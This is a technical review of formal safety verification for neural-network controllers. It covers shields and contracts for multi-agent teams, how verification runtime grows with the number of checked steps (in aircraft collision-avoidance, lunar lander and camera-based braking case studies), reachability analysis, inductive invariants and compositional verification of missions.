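The evaluation covers six cooperative environments and 15 variants of the algorithms. Eight variants have no shield, five have ordinary shields and two use contracts. One of the five with ordinary shields controls the team centrally and serves as an upper benchmark for reward.

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. If the agents have separate permissions without promises, a holder might walk away, so the runner may not enter the doors. Under the certified contract, each holder must stay on its plate until the team reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

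No set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the team rule in this environment or in two others, a warehouse and a routing task. In the warehouse, for example, a robot carrying a requested shelf and an unloaded robot blocking its path may have to make compatible moves in the same step. Adalat and colleagues report that wherever ordinary separate shields were available, contracts increased reward to nearly that of the centrally controlled team.

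The teams were small, with two learning agents in five environments and three in Pressure Plate. Each variant ran with three random seeds. The experiments measured how much reward the contracts preserve, and the evidence for safety comes from the theorem. Selecting contracts did not noticeably lengthen training, but that comparison excludes the time needed to build the library.

### A joint proof for separate masks

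The certification still builds a product over all the agents. S contains the state of the whole team, and each agent adds a monitor. For four robots on nine tiles, S has at least 6,561 elements. If each monitor has two states, X has at least 104,976 elements. With 625 joint actions for each element, the algorithm may have to examine more than 65 million combinations.

The restriction to rectangles doesn't reduce this work, because a single joint action is itself a rectangle with one permitted action per agent. An element therefore remains after the third step exactly when at least one joint action keeps the team in W, which is the test a central shield would apply. The method separates the agents' behaviour only after certification.

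Brorholt and colleagues avoid the product by computing each shield from a few variables. Both studies include a line of cars. Brorholt and colleagues use ten cars, while Adalat and colleagues use three and limit speeds to between 0 and 2 and the gap to 20. An ordered set of contracts can take little computation to certify, but two agents cannot each rely on the other. They can in a circular set, though certifying it this way requires a joint model.

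The certificate is also about the masks rather than the networks, so it holds for any policy that chooses only from its mask, including an untrained one. This is why it can guarantee safety during training and why retraining an agent doesn't invalidate it. But the masks have to stay in place after deployment, because the certificate doesn't guarantee that a trained network will avoid forbidden actions without them.

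Verification could close that gap. Given a certified rectangle for every element of W, a verifier could check each network separately to see whether it always chooses an action inside its mask. If every network passed, the team would be safe without shields. Each query would contain only one network, however many agents the team has. Adalat and colleagues don't run such checks, and the guarantee would hold only if their finite model of the environment covered every situation the networks can meet.

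### The question the survey leaves open

Marzari and colleagues ask when agent-wise verification is enough to guarantee team safety. They define a team as failing if at least one agent breaks its rule, so the answer depends on how the rules are written. At the doorway, the rule "never choose 1" is sound for both agents, but it rejects a safe team that always plays (1, 0). The rule "either action is fine" accepts a team that plays (1, 1), which is unsafe.

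The examples in this section suggest a sufficient condition. Let Uᵢ(s) be the actions that agent i's rule permits in state s. Separate checks prove that the team is safe if there is a set of states W such that:

- W contains every starting state and no unsafe state.
- From every state s in W, every joint action in U₁(s) × … × Uₙ(s) leads only to states in W.
- In every state s in W, each agent's network chooses an action in Uᵢ(s).

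Only the last requirement involves the networks, and it splits into one problem per agent. For the two approaching robots, W is the set of distances from 1 to 5, and each rule permits moves of up to 0.5 · (d − 1). The second requirement concerns all the agents at once, but in that example checking it takes one line of arithmetic.

If a team of deterministic feed-forward networks is safe, rules of this kind always exist. W can be the set of states the team reaches, and Uᵢ(s) the one action that network i chooses in s. But writing those rules down would require solving the joint problem first. The open question is which teams have rules simple enough to find and check with less computation than the joint problem takes.

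Recurrent policies make separate checks harder, and Marzari and colleagues also ask how verification should account for coordination stored in hidden states. Suppose two robots have learned to take turns at the doorway by counting steps internally. Either may enter from the same position, depending on the count, so no useful rule about positions alone would prove them safe. The contract would have to specify whose turn it is, and the verifier would have to prove that the two counts never disagree.

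## How runtime grows with the number of checked steps

A proof about a run of k steps must account for everything the controllers can do at each step. This applies to joint queries and to single-agent queries that cover a whole run instead of a single decision. Each extra step usually adds about the same number of variables and constraints, so the query for a longer run is easy to write. Solving it may take slightly longer or hundreds of times as long, depending largely on how precisely the verifier can bound the system's state.

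### What complexity theory predicts

No general procedure can verify safety for runs of unlimited length, because a closed loop can imitate any computer program. In their 2021 proof, Akintunde and colleagues treat the program's memory as an endless tape of symbols. Two numbers in the environment's state store the tape on either side of the program's current position, one digit per cell. If the left part is 0.21 and the program writes a 1 and moves right, the new left part is (1 + 0.21) × 0.1 = 0.121. Moving left instead removes the first digit, which leaves 0.21 × 10 − 2 = 0.1.

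The proof needs only one agent, one starting state and an environment without randomness. It works whether the environment or the network does all the computing. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from having several agents, and verifying them separately doesn't remove it. However, the proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A real controller stores finitely many digits, so a program could in principle check every state, but a single 64-bit variable can take up to 2⁶⁴ values.

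Deciding whether the system stays safe for up to k steps is coNP-complete, even when k is 1, because a single pass through a network can encode a hard logic problem. Replaying the run is enough to check a counterexample, but finding one or ruling it out is hard. Adding steps makes the problem larger, but it stays in the same complexity class.

Akintunde and colleagues also consider a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), which can combine "on every path" with "on some path", as in "whatever the pilot does now, some response at the next step leads back to safety". They prove that verifying such properties is PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. To prove this, they translate statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that makes this formula true" into a closed loop. Each step sets one variable to true or false, and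 the network counts how many parts of the formula are satisfied.

Their upper bound is coNExpTime, a class in which a counterexample may be exponentially large. Suppose the environment has b possible responses at every step. A counterexample to "every run is safe at step k" is a single unsafe run, and the MILP used to find it grows in proportion to k × b. A counterexample to "some run is safe at step k" must cover all the runs, each unsafe at that step, so its MILP can grow in proportion to k × bᵏ. With three responses and ten steps, there are 59,049 runs to cover.

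Hosseini and colleagues prove that the basic division between properties with and without a step limit also holds for teams whose agents have memory. They write the properties in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along each run. A procedure can verify any property that refers to a fixed number of steps, but no procedure can verify all properties without such a limit.

### How a linear formula can take exponential time

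The earlier toy network shows how a fairly small formula can require a very large search. At every step, the network takes new values of p and q between 0 and 1, adds max(0, q − p) − (p + q) to z, and replaces a negative result with 0. The claim to verify is that z is at most 2 at step k.

Interval arithmetic can prove this only up to step 2. A tighter method uses a straight line as the upper bound for a ReLU. For any x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Replacing x with q − p gives a limit on how much z can rise in one step:

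(q − p + 1)/2 − (p + q) = ½ − 1.5p − 0.5q ≤ ½

The upper bound on z now grows by half a unit per step, so it proves the claim up to step 4. At step 5 the bound is 2.5, so the verifier has to branch. It picks one of the five steps and treats q ≥ p and q < p as separate cases. If q ≥ p, z changes by at most (q − p) − (p + q) = −2p before the cut-off at 0, and if q < p, by at most −(p + q). Neither is positive, so z can't rise at that step. The other four steps add at most 2 in total, so the claim holds.

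At step 6 the verifier has to branch on two of the steps, which gives four subproblems. At step k it needs 2ᵏ⁻⁴.

| Steps | Undecided ReLU units in the formula | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 64 |
| 20 | 40 | 65,536 |
| 30 | 60 | 67,108,864 |

A verifier that worked through the steps in order would avoid this growth. It could use two cases to prove that z is 0 after step 1, start step 2 from that fact, and repeat, so 30 steps would take 60 cases. The formula would be the same, but the verifier would have an exact bound on z at each step before starting the next.

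### One aircraft and three pilot responses

In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Akintunde and colleagues measured how runtime grows with the number of checked steps for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots. Only one aircraft had the system in this test. The controller consisted of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. At every one-second step, the pilot could respond to the advice with one of three accelerations. After "do not descend", for example, these ranged from a quarter to a third of the acceleration due to gravity.

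The intruder started between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, which was descending towards it. The property required a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after exactly k steps.

The researchers compared a single MILP with their "compositional" encoding, which splits the problem by branch rather than by agent. This gives 3ᵏ smaller MILPs, one for each sequence of pilot responses. The researchers solved these both one after another and in parallel with eight worker processes, and stopped any run after two hours. The table shows times in seconds for an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, from which the aircraft stayed safe at every step tested.

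| Steps | Variables in the single MILP | Single MILP | Number of small MILPs | Small MILPs in sequence | Small MILPs in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,996 | 0.039 | 3 | 0.728 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 5,987 | 4.40 | 9 | 5.39 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 8,978 | 23.3 | 27 | 26.1 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 11,969 | over 2 hours | 81 | 110 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 14,960 | over 2 hours | 243 | 434 | 146 |
| 6 | 17,951 | over 2 hours | 729 | 2,174 | 797 |

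The single MILP gained 2,991 variables with each additional step. Going from 3 to 4 steps made it a third larger but increased the solving time from 23 seconds to more than two hours, a factor of at least 300.

The "small" MILPs were nearly the same size as the single one. At six steps, the largest had 17,933 variables, 18 fewer than the single MILP. The difference is three per step, which matches the three binary variables that select the pilot's response in the single MILP. Each small MILP still contains a copy of the controller for every step. Its advantage is that the pilot's responses are fixed, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for all three possible responses at once when it calculates the aircraft's possible positions.

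When solved one after another, the small MILPs took an average of 0.24 seconds each at one step and 3.0 seconds each at six. The average time grew 12-fold while the number of MILPs grew 243-fold, so most of the growth in total time came from the number of MILPs. Eight parallel workers made the six-step check 2.7 times as fast, but a seventh step would have tripled the number of MILPs again. Without parallel workers, splitting was slightly slower than the single MILP at three steps, so much of its early advantage came from parallel computing.

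Splitting the MILP was especially useful in the unsafe case. With an initial descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft were too close at steps 2 to 5. At step 5, the parallel workers found a counterexample in 3.8 seconds, while the single MILP took 751 seconds. Solving the small MILPs in sequence took only 2.2 seconds because the first one had a solution.

In another counterexample, the ownship was initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. The system told the pilot to climb at all three steps, and the pilot chose the gentlest permitted acceleration each time. The ownship had stopped descending by the third step, but the gap had already shrunk to 97.7 feet.

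Checking one step doesn't show that the earlier steps were safe. From 28.5 feet per second, the check at step 6 succeeds because the aircraft have moved apart again by then, but they were too close at the four steps before. To prove safety throughout the six seconds, an engineer has to check every step or combine all six conditions in one formula.

### The same test with tighter bounds

The 2021 journal version reverses the main result. Akintunde and colleagues rewrote the aircraft encoding to calculate the narrowest possible range for every variable. The controller selects one of its nine networks based on the previous advice. If the ranges show that this advice can only have been "clear of conflict", the MILP includes one network instead of nine. Including fewer networks reduces the number of possible pieces of advice, which narrows the range of accelerations and, in turn, the range of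 positions at the next step.

With this encoding, the single MILP took 0.14 seconds for the four-step check that had previously run for two hours without an answer. The researchers attribute the single MILP's good performance to the tight bounds, but they also used a newer solver and a faster computer, which may explain part of the improvement. The time limit was now one hour, and the small MILPs were solved in parallel. The table gives the times in seconds.

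| Initial descent | Steps | Single MILP | Small MILPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | 4 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 19.5 ft/s | 8 | 0.22 | 14.7 |
| 19.5 ft/s | 10 | 0.48 | 172 |
| 39 ft/s | 9 | 228 | 98 |
| 39.5 ft/s | 9 | 65 | 153 |
| 39.5 ft/s | 10 | 1,302 | 1,109 |
| 40.5 ft/s | 9 | 59 | 0.47 |
| 40.5 ft/s | 10 | 1,552 | 3,435 |

From 19.5 feet per second, the single MILP needed less than half a second even for ten steps. The split took almost three minutes, although its bounds ruled out every branch without running the solver, because the program still had to construct all 59,049 branches. From step 6 onwards, each extra step made the split take about three times as long, or slightly more.

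Runtime grew steeply again near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting speeds, where the ranges are wider and the verifier can't rule out branches as easily. At a starting speed of 39.5 feet per second, the single MILP took 20 times as long for ten steps as for nine. At 43.5 feet per second, no method finished the ten-step check within an hour.

Neither encoding was consistently faster in these borderline cases. The split took 0.47 seconds for nine steps from 40.5 feet per second. That is far too short to construct all 19,683 branches, so it must have found a counterexample early. At ten steps from the same speed, the split took more than twice as long as the single MILP.

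The split had a much clearer advantage in the slippery-ice example. The agent moves on a three-by-three grid with two holes, and its network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Proving that it avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the single MILP and 10 seconds with the split. At nine steps, the single MILP exceeded the one-hour limit, while the split took 33 seconds.

Bounds explain this result too. The agent starts on a known tile, so each branch leads to one exact tile at every step. The single MILP has to cover all the outcomes together. If the agent tries to move down from the middle tile, it may land on the tile below or slip to the left or right. Nine variables record its position, with a 1 for the occupied tile and 0 for the others. For each of the three possible tiles, the bounds only limit the variable to between 0 and 1, which also allows the agent to be on all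 three tiles at once or on none. These loose ranges become the network's input for the next step, and the ranges get looser with each further step.

### Recurrent policies over ten steps

Hosseini and colleagues verify recurrent policies by combining a fast approximate method with an exact one.

The fast method, bound propagation through time, starts from a box that gives lower and upper limits for every environment variable and every agent's hidden state. For each step up to t, it calculates a new box that contains everything the closed loop can reach from the previous box. Each step needs one calculation of the same kind, so runtime grows roughly in proportion to t, but Marzari and Marchesini point out that over-approximation errors accumulate over long horizons.

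The exact method, recursive MILP, adds one copy of the system per step. If the constraints for one copy contain m binary variables, the query for step t contains at most (t + 1) × m. An earlier method, from 2019, rewrites the recurrent network as an equivalent feed-forward network, which grows rapidly as the history it must reproduce gets longer. Marzari and Marchesini describe the complexity of this kind of unrolling as exponential in the horizon.

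Adaptive splitting uses the boxes to fix ReLU units before the exact solver starts. It doesn't divide the problem by agent.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags in unpredictable wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, so ten steps involve up to 640 on/off choices in the policy alone. They checked whether the spacecraft's tilt is below a given limit after exactly t steps. The table shows runtimes in seconds for the tightest limit, 6 degrees, with a cut-off at 10,000 seconds.

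| Step | 2019 method | Recursive MILP alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,729 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 148 | 101 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336 | 193 |
| 9 | over 10,000 | 776 | 235 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Bound propagation alone settled the first three steps. At step 4 its bounds were too loose, so the combined method had to call the exact solver, which raised the runtime from 0.2 to 33 seconds.

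From step 4 to step 10, the runtime of recursive MILP alone grew by an average factor of 1.75 per step, and that of the combined method by 1.51. The 2019 method's runtime grew by a factor of about 4.4 per step between steps 1 and 5. Better encodings therefore reduced the growth rate as well as the time for each query, but the growth was still roughly exponential. If the combined method's runtime kept growing at the same rate, it would reach the 10,000-second cut-off after about eight more steps.

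At step 5 the combined method was about 170 times as fast as the 2019 method. Its advantage over recursive MILP alone was smaller but grew with the horizon, from a factor of 1.5 at step 4 to 3.5 at step 10 for the tightest tilt limit and about 4 for the two looser ones. Hosseini and colleagues put this advantage at around an order of magnitude for larger horizons, which is more than they measured at step 10. One likely reason for the growth is that a longer run contains more units whose state is known in advance, and each such unit halves the number of possible patterns.

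The size of the network can matter as much as the number of steps, so a horizon that is practical to check for one controller may be impractical for another twice as large. In another test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and bring it very close to vertical. Checking up to step 20 took 183 seconds for a policy with 10 recurrent units and 6,012 seconds for one with 20. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, the check exceeded the cut-off.

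### Two and four agents

Hosseini and colleagues also measured runtime growth for teams in Simple Spread, the landmark-covering task used earlier to count on/off patterns. They tested two agents with two landmarks and four agents with four. Each agent could start anywhere in a square and observed the positions of all agents and landmarks.

The experiments tested whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, with time limits t of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with t, as it did for a single agent. Neither property concerns collisions or whether the team covers all the landmarks. The queries still have to include every agent, because the output of the first agent's network depends on the other agents' positions.

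The measured runtimes grew far more slowly than the worst-case number of on/off patterns. Two team sizes are too few to establish how runtime depends on the number of agents.

### Replacing the MILP solver

A more recent approach keeps the unrolled system but uses a different search method. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state in *Closing the Loop* that MILP encodings don't scale to large networks and that methods that calculate reachable sets one step at a time lose too much precision. They instead build one computational graph for the whole horizon, with a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each step, and calculate linear bounds through the entire graph.

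Linear bounds preserve some of the connections between time steps. A box might give only a fixed range for a robot's position at step 5, such as 2 to 8 metres. A linear bound can cap that position at the starting position plus 3 metres, so the cap is lower for a robot that starts further back.

Physical equations are often curved, and the bounds must enclose the curves. Akinwande and colleagues first enclose each curved function between two surfaces made of flat pieces, then replace each surface with a single flat one that the bound calculation can handle. Using single flat surfaces is fast but leaves a larger gap around the true function, especially where the curve bends sharply or the range of states is wide.

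If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the CLIPPER algorithm splits the problem into subproblems. It can fix a ReLU unit as on or off, as other verifiers do, or split the range of a state variable at one time step in two, which lets the flat surfaces fit the curve more closely on each side. A graphics processor calculates the bounds for many subproblems at the same time.

Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over the best earlier tools. They formulate the method for one controller, but it could also represent a team, because several feed-forward controllers side by side can be treated as one large network. Each step of the graph would then contain every agent's network. Parallel hardware makes each round of the search faster, but the number of subproblems can still double with each division.

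### No standard benchmark

A 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues found no standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling an environment, its uncertainty and properties that refer to time, and they call scalability the dominant bottleneck. Their comparison of verification tools covers single decisions under sensor noise, a type of problem that has a common file format.

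The studies share no benchmark, so their runtimes don't establish which method handles long horizons best. The aircraft system had nine feed-forward networks and a pilot with three responses, while the lunar lander system had one recurrent network and wind. The studies also used different solvers, computers and time limits. Step counts are hard to compare too, because a step can represent any length of time. Ten steps cover ten seconds for the aircraft, but one second for a robot that chooses an action ten times per second.

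A useful benchmark would fix the trained networks, the environment model and the starting states, and vary only the number of steps. It would also need to specify whether the property must hold at step k or at every step up to k. Fixing the starting states matters because, in the aircraft results, the single MILP took half a second to check ten steps from one initial descent speed and almost 22 minutes from another, with the same networks, solver and computer.

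## Ways to avoid unrolling a long horizon

At ten decisions per second, an hour of driving takes 36,000 steps. Unrolling that many steps is infeasible, since Hosseini and colleagues needed 100 minutes to check 20 steps of a small recurrent network. To cover longer runs, a verifier can pass a set of possible states from one short query to the next, prove that no single step leaves a safe set, or split the mission into subtasks and check each separately.

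### Passing a set from step to step

The method that needs the least computation covers one step per query. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a solver finds the smallest and largest value that each state variable can take at the next step. These limits form a box, which becomes the starting set for the next step. A car with four state variables needs eight small MILPs per step, however long the run.

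The box also contains states that no run reaches, and the next query includes them too. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, and each step turns the point (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin. The starting states fill the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1. After one step this square stands on its corner, and the smallest box around it extends from −1.41 to 1.41 in both directions. The next query turns that whole box and returns a box from −2 to 2. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

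A query that unrolls two steps avoids this error. Two steps rotate the square by a quarter turn, which maps it onto itself, so the box after two steps is exact. With a neural controller, unrolling usually reduces the error without removing it.

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, call this growth the wrapping effect. The growth can speed up suddenly, because a network is harder to approximate over a wider range of inputs, and a poorer approximation widens the next set further. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the verifier replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error margin, which grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

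### Deciding when to unroll

Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice between fast one-step queries and slow unrolled ones. Their algorithm computes the set after one step, then the set after two steps directly from the start, then three, until it estimates that a longer query would exceed the time budget. It covers the rest of the run in blocks of roughly the longest length that fit the budget. Starting this way keeps the early sets tight, which matters because early errors have the most time to grow.

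The table shows their results for a simulated car whose controller has 100 neurons. It compares the computed boxes with boxes drawn around a million simulated states, so a value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Total volume of the boxes | Total width of the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10 s |
| Unrolling chosen by hand | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 s |
| Unrolling chosen automatically | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 s |

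The one-step boxes were less than twice as wide as they should have been, but their volumes look much worse because the excess multiplies across the car's state variables.

When the horizon is split into blocks, the number of on/off patterns grows exponentially only with the length of a block. With ten binary variables per step, unrolling 30 steps gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), while ten blocks of three steps give at most 10 × 2³⁰ (about 11 billion). Sidrane and Tumova note that their method is a heuristic, so a larger time budget doesn't always produce tighter sets.

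For recurrent networks, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) limits the size of the reachable set's description, not the number of steps. An exact description grows with the number of undecided ReLU units (those whose input could be positive or negative) across all the steps so far. To stay within a chosen size, the method replaces the graph of some units with a triangle that encloses it. It scores each unit by the triangle's area, since a small triangle adds few states that the system can't reach. For an input between −2 and 3, the area is 3.

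### A braking car with a camera

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tested unrolling on a much larger controller. This controller is a network that uses camera images to decide how hard a car should brake as it approaches a stopped vehicle. Nobody can write a formula for every image a real camera might produce, so a second network replaces the camera and generates each image from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The proofs cover the images this generator can produce, which may differ from those of a real camera.

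Cai and colleagues divided distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into a 100 × 100 grid, with each cell spanning 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. They left the four scene variables undivided, so every query covers their full range.

For each cell, the verifier bounds where the car can be after one, two or three steps and marks every cell those bounds touch. A backward search then finds every cell from which a chain of marked cells leads to a crash. The remaining cells are safe for runs of any length. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells the method proved safe for a convolutional controller, a type of network common in image processing. The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second, so the table follows the main text.

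| Decisions per second | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Unsafe in simulation | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 3.5% |

At 20 decisions per second, the one-step method couldn't prove any cell safe, even for a car that was almost 60 metres away and nearly stationary. In one 0.05-second step, a car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres. If it starts near the edge of its cell, it can cross into the next one. The method then treats that whole cell as reachable, including its far edge, and the same thing happens at the next step. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the reachable cells extend to the obstacle, although a real car at that speed would need more than three minutes to get there without braking.

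Slower controllers were therefore easier to verify, although they drove slightly worse and crashed from more cells in simulation. The number of cells proved safe depends mostly on how much time each query covers. Queries covering 0.1 seconds proved 384 cells safe as two short steps and 390 as one longer step. At 0.2 seconds the figures were 2,892 and 2,859. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes a related problem, in which very short steps make the system appear able to stay in its first cell forever when it would really have to leave.

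For the controller with ten decisions per second, verification took about 125 GPU-hours with one step, 169 with two and 374 with three. Using three steps instead of one took about three times the computation and proved about 15 times as many cells safe. A controller with transformer layers gave almost the same safety results but needed 2,631 GPU-hours for one step and 3,609 for three. These totals are approximate because they combine several kinds of machine.

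Unrolling achieved less for the added computing time in the study's other test, where a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Cai and colleagues analyzed this network exactly instead of using bounds. Unrolling a second step raised the computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours, a factor of 77. It reduced the set of positions and headings in which the aircraft could end up from 383 grid cells to 240, out of 16,384.

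### Checking one step from every state in a set

In the taxiing test, the computed set stopped changing after 22 to 26 seconds of simulated time. It was then an inductive invariant, a set that no step can leave, so the proof holds for any number of further steps. An engineer can also propose a candidate invariant and check it directly. The candidate must contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones, which is usually easy to confirm. Showing that no step leaves the set is the hard part.

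Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split this last condition between the controller and its environment. Let I be the candidate set, f the network and τ the rule for how the environment responds. The joint condition is that if s is in I and the network chooses a = f(s), every next state s′ in τ(s, a) is also in I. The split version uses an intermediate statement B, called a bridge:

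- If s is in I and a = f(s), then B(s, a) holds.
- If B(s, a) holds and s′ is in τ(s, a), then s′ is in I.

The first condition involves only the network, so a neural network verifier can check it. The second involves only the environment, so it suits an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be true.

Zhou and Tripakis illustrate the bridge with a counter that starts at 0. The environment resets the counter if the network's output is at least 0, and adds 1 otherwise. The network outputs −1 when the counter is at 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when it is at 3, so the counter cycles through these four values. The bridge "the output is −1 or 1" is true but too weak, because it would allow an output of −1 when the counter is at 3, which would take the counter to 4. A working bridge must relate the output to the counter's value, as "−1 at 0, 1 or 2, and 1 at 3" does.

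Their algorithm constructs such a bridge automatically:

1. Start with the whole candidate set as one box.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output for every state in the box.
3. Ask the SMT solver whether every state in the box, combined with every output within those bounds, leads back into the candidate set. If so, add the box and its output bounds to the bridge.
4. If every such combination leads out of the set, stop and reject the candidate.
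5. Otherwise, cut the box in half along each dimension and repeat from step 2 for each piece.

If no boxes remain, the candidate is an inductive invariant. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, and the algorithm cuts finely only where tighter bounds are necessary.

The tests used a single object moving in a two-dimensional maze. At each step the network outputs a and b, and the object moves from (x, y) to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). It must stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. The candidate set was slightly smaller, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. In a second version of the maze, noise shortened each move by up to half. The networks had two layers of equal size. The table gives the times in seconds.

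| Neurons per layer | Joint check | Split check | Joint check, noisy maze | Split check, noisy maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 3,002 | 0.42 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | over 1 hour | 0.46 |
| 64 | over 1 hour | 0.76 | over 1 hour | 0.61 |
| 128 | over 1 hour | 2.21 (rejected) | over 1 hour | 1.43 |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.94 | over 1 hour | 5.23 |

The joint check exceeded the one-hour limit for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer, while the split check always finished within about five seconds. The largest network in the noisy maze needed 102 cuts, each producing four boxes, so the verifier had to bound the network's output for 409 boxes.

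Part of this advantage comes from the tools. The joint check used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on an ordinary processor, while the split check also used a specialised network verifier on a graphics card. Zhou and Tripakis also tried specialised verifiers on the joint problem, but those tools couldn't express an environment that adds the network's output to its input. The comparison doesn't include a MILP solver, which can encode this environment directly.

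### When the candidate is wrong

For the network with 128 neurons per layer in the maze without noise, the algorithm found a box inside the candidate set where every state moves out of the set. This proves the set isn't an inductive invariant, but not that the system is unsafe, because the object may never enter that box. With the counter, for example, a candidate set of 0 to 5 fails if the network can output −1 at 5, because the counter would then move to 6, even though a counter that starts at 0 never gets past 3.

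The rejected network does appear to be safe for some time. Zhou and Tripakis also ran NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets step by step, on the maze without noise, and it verified this network for 50 steps. Proving that the network is safe forever would require another candidate. The researchers had used the same candidate for every network, although they trained each one separately.

NNV couldn't verify the networks with 40 and 512 neurons per layer for 50 steps, because its over-approximated sets extended beyond the safe region. The invariant check proved both networks safe for runs of unlimited length, because it never passes a set from one step to the next, so error doesn't accumulate.

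The algorithm may also never stop. For example, if a state in the candidate set moves exactly to the set's edge, output bounds with any slack will include points outside the set, however small the boxes become. Zhou and Tripakis don't guarantee that their algorithm stops, though it did in all 18 tests.

### Cutting a mission into subtasks

Some systems have no simple set of states that they never leave, but they pass through predictable states at certain points. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021), a small racing car has to drive around a track without touching the walls. The track may combine five kinds of segment in any order: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

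Each segment has an entry region and an exit region. The verifier proves that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without hitting a wall. It must also prove that every exit region lies inside the entry region of every segment that might come next. If both conditions hold, the car can safely complete a track of any length. The over-approximation error can't build up over a lap, because each proof starts again from a fixed entry region.

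The regions have to be small for this to work. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the computed entry region is only 8 centimetres across and allows the car's heading to vary by less than half a degree. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged it slightly for the proofs. The car senses its surroundings only through 21 laser distance readings, which another network uses to select the controller. That network can misclassify a sharp turn as a straight when the corner is still out of range, so the proof also has to cover cases where it selects the wrong controller.

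The researchers divided the entry region for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Verifying one piece took an average of about 6 to 12 hours, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. The four turns together needed about 36,500 hours of computation, which would take 19 days on their 80-core machine if each piece used one core. A longer track would not increase the computation needed. The networks took up about 5% of the time, and most of the rest went on the car's motion and on separate cases for which wall each laser beam hits.

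Straights can have any length, so Ivanov and colleagues needed a form of induction. An invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves, was hard to find because a car near the edge of the set and facing slightly outwards leaves it before the controller steers the car back. They proved instead that the car always returns to a smaller set after a certain number of steps and stays within a larger safe set in the meantime.

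### How failure probabilities add up

If each subtask has a proof, the whole chain is safe within the model. If each subtask only has a probability of success, the chance of failure grows with the number of subtasks. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, prove a lower bound for such chains. Let pᵢ be a probability with which subtask i succeeds from every one of its entry states. For a fixed sequence of m subtasks, the bound is

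Pr(mission succeeds) ≥ p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

The bound holds even if the subtasks aren't independent. One subtask may often leave the agent in a state that makes the next one harder, but pᵢ already covers the worst entry state.

If each subtask has a 1% chance of failure, a mission fails at most 9.6% of the time with ten subtasks and at most 39.5% with 50. When the individual chances are small, this bound is close to their sum. To keep the failure rate of a 50-subtask mission below 5%, an engineer therefore has to limit each subtask's failure rate to about 0.1%.

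Neary and colleagues tested the method on an agent crossing a maze with lava in some rooms. The agent had to reach its goal with a probability of at least 95%. Two of the four subtasks on the shortest route were risky, so each of those two needed a success rate of about 97.5%. One of them still succeeded only 88% of the time after its full training budget, which ruled out that route even if the other three subtasks never failed. The algorithm then switched to a longer route around the lava, with five subtasks that each had to succeed 99% of the time, giving an overall probability of 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%.

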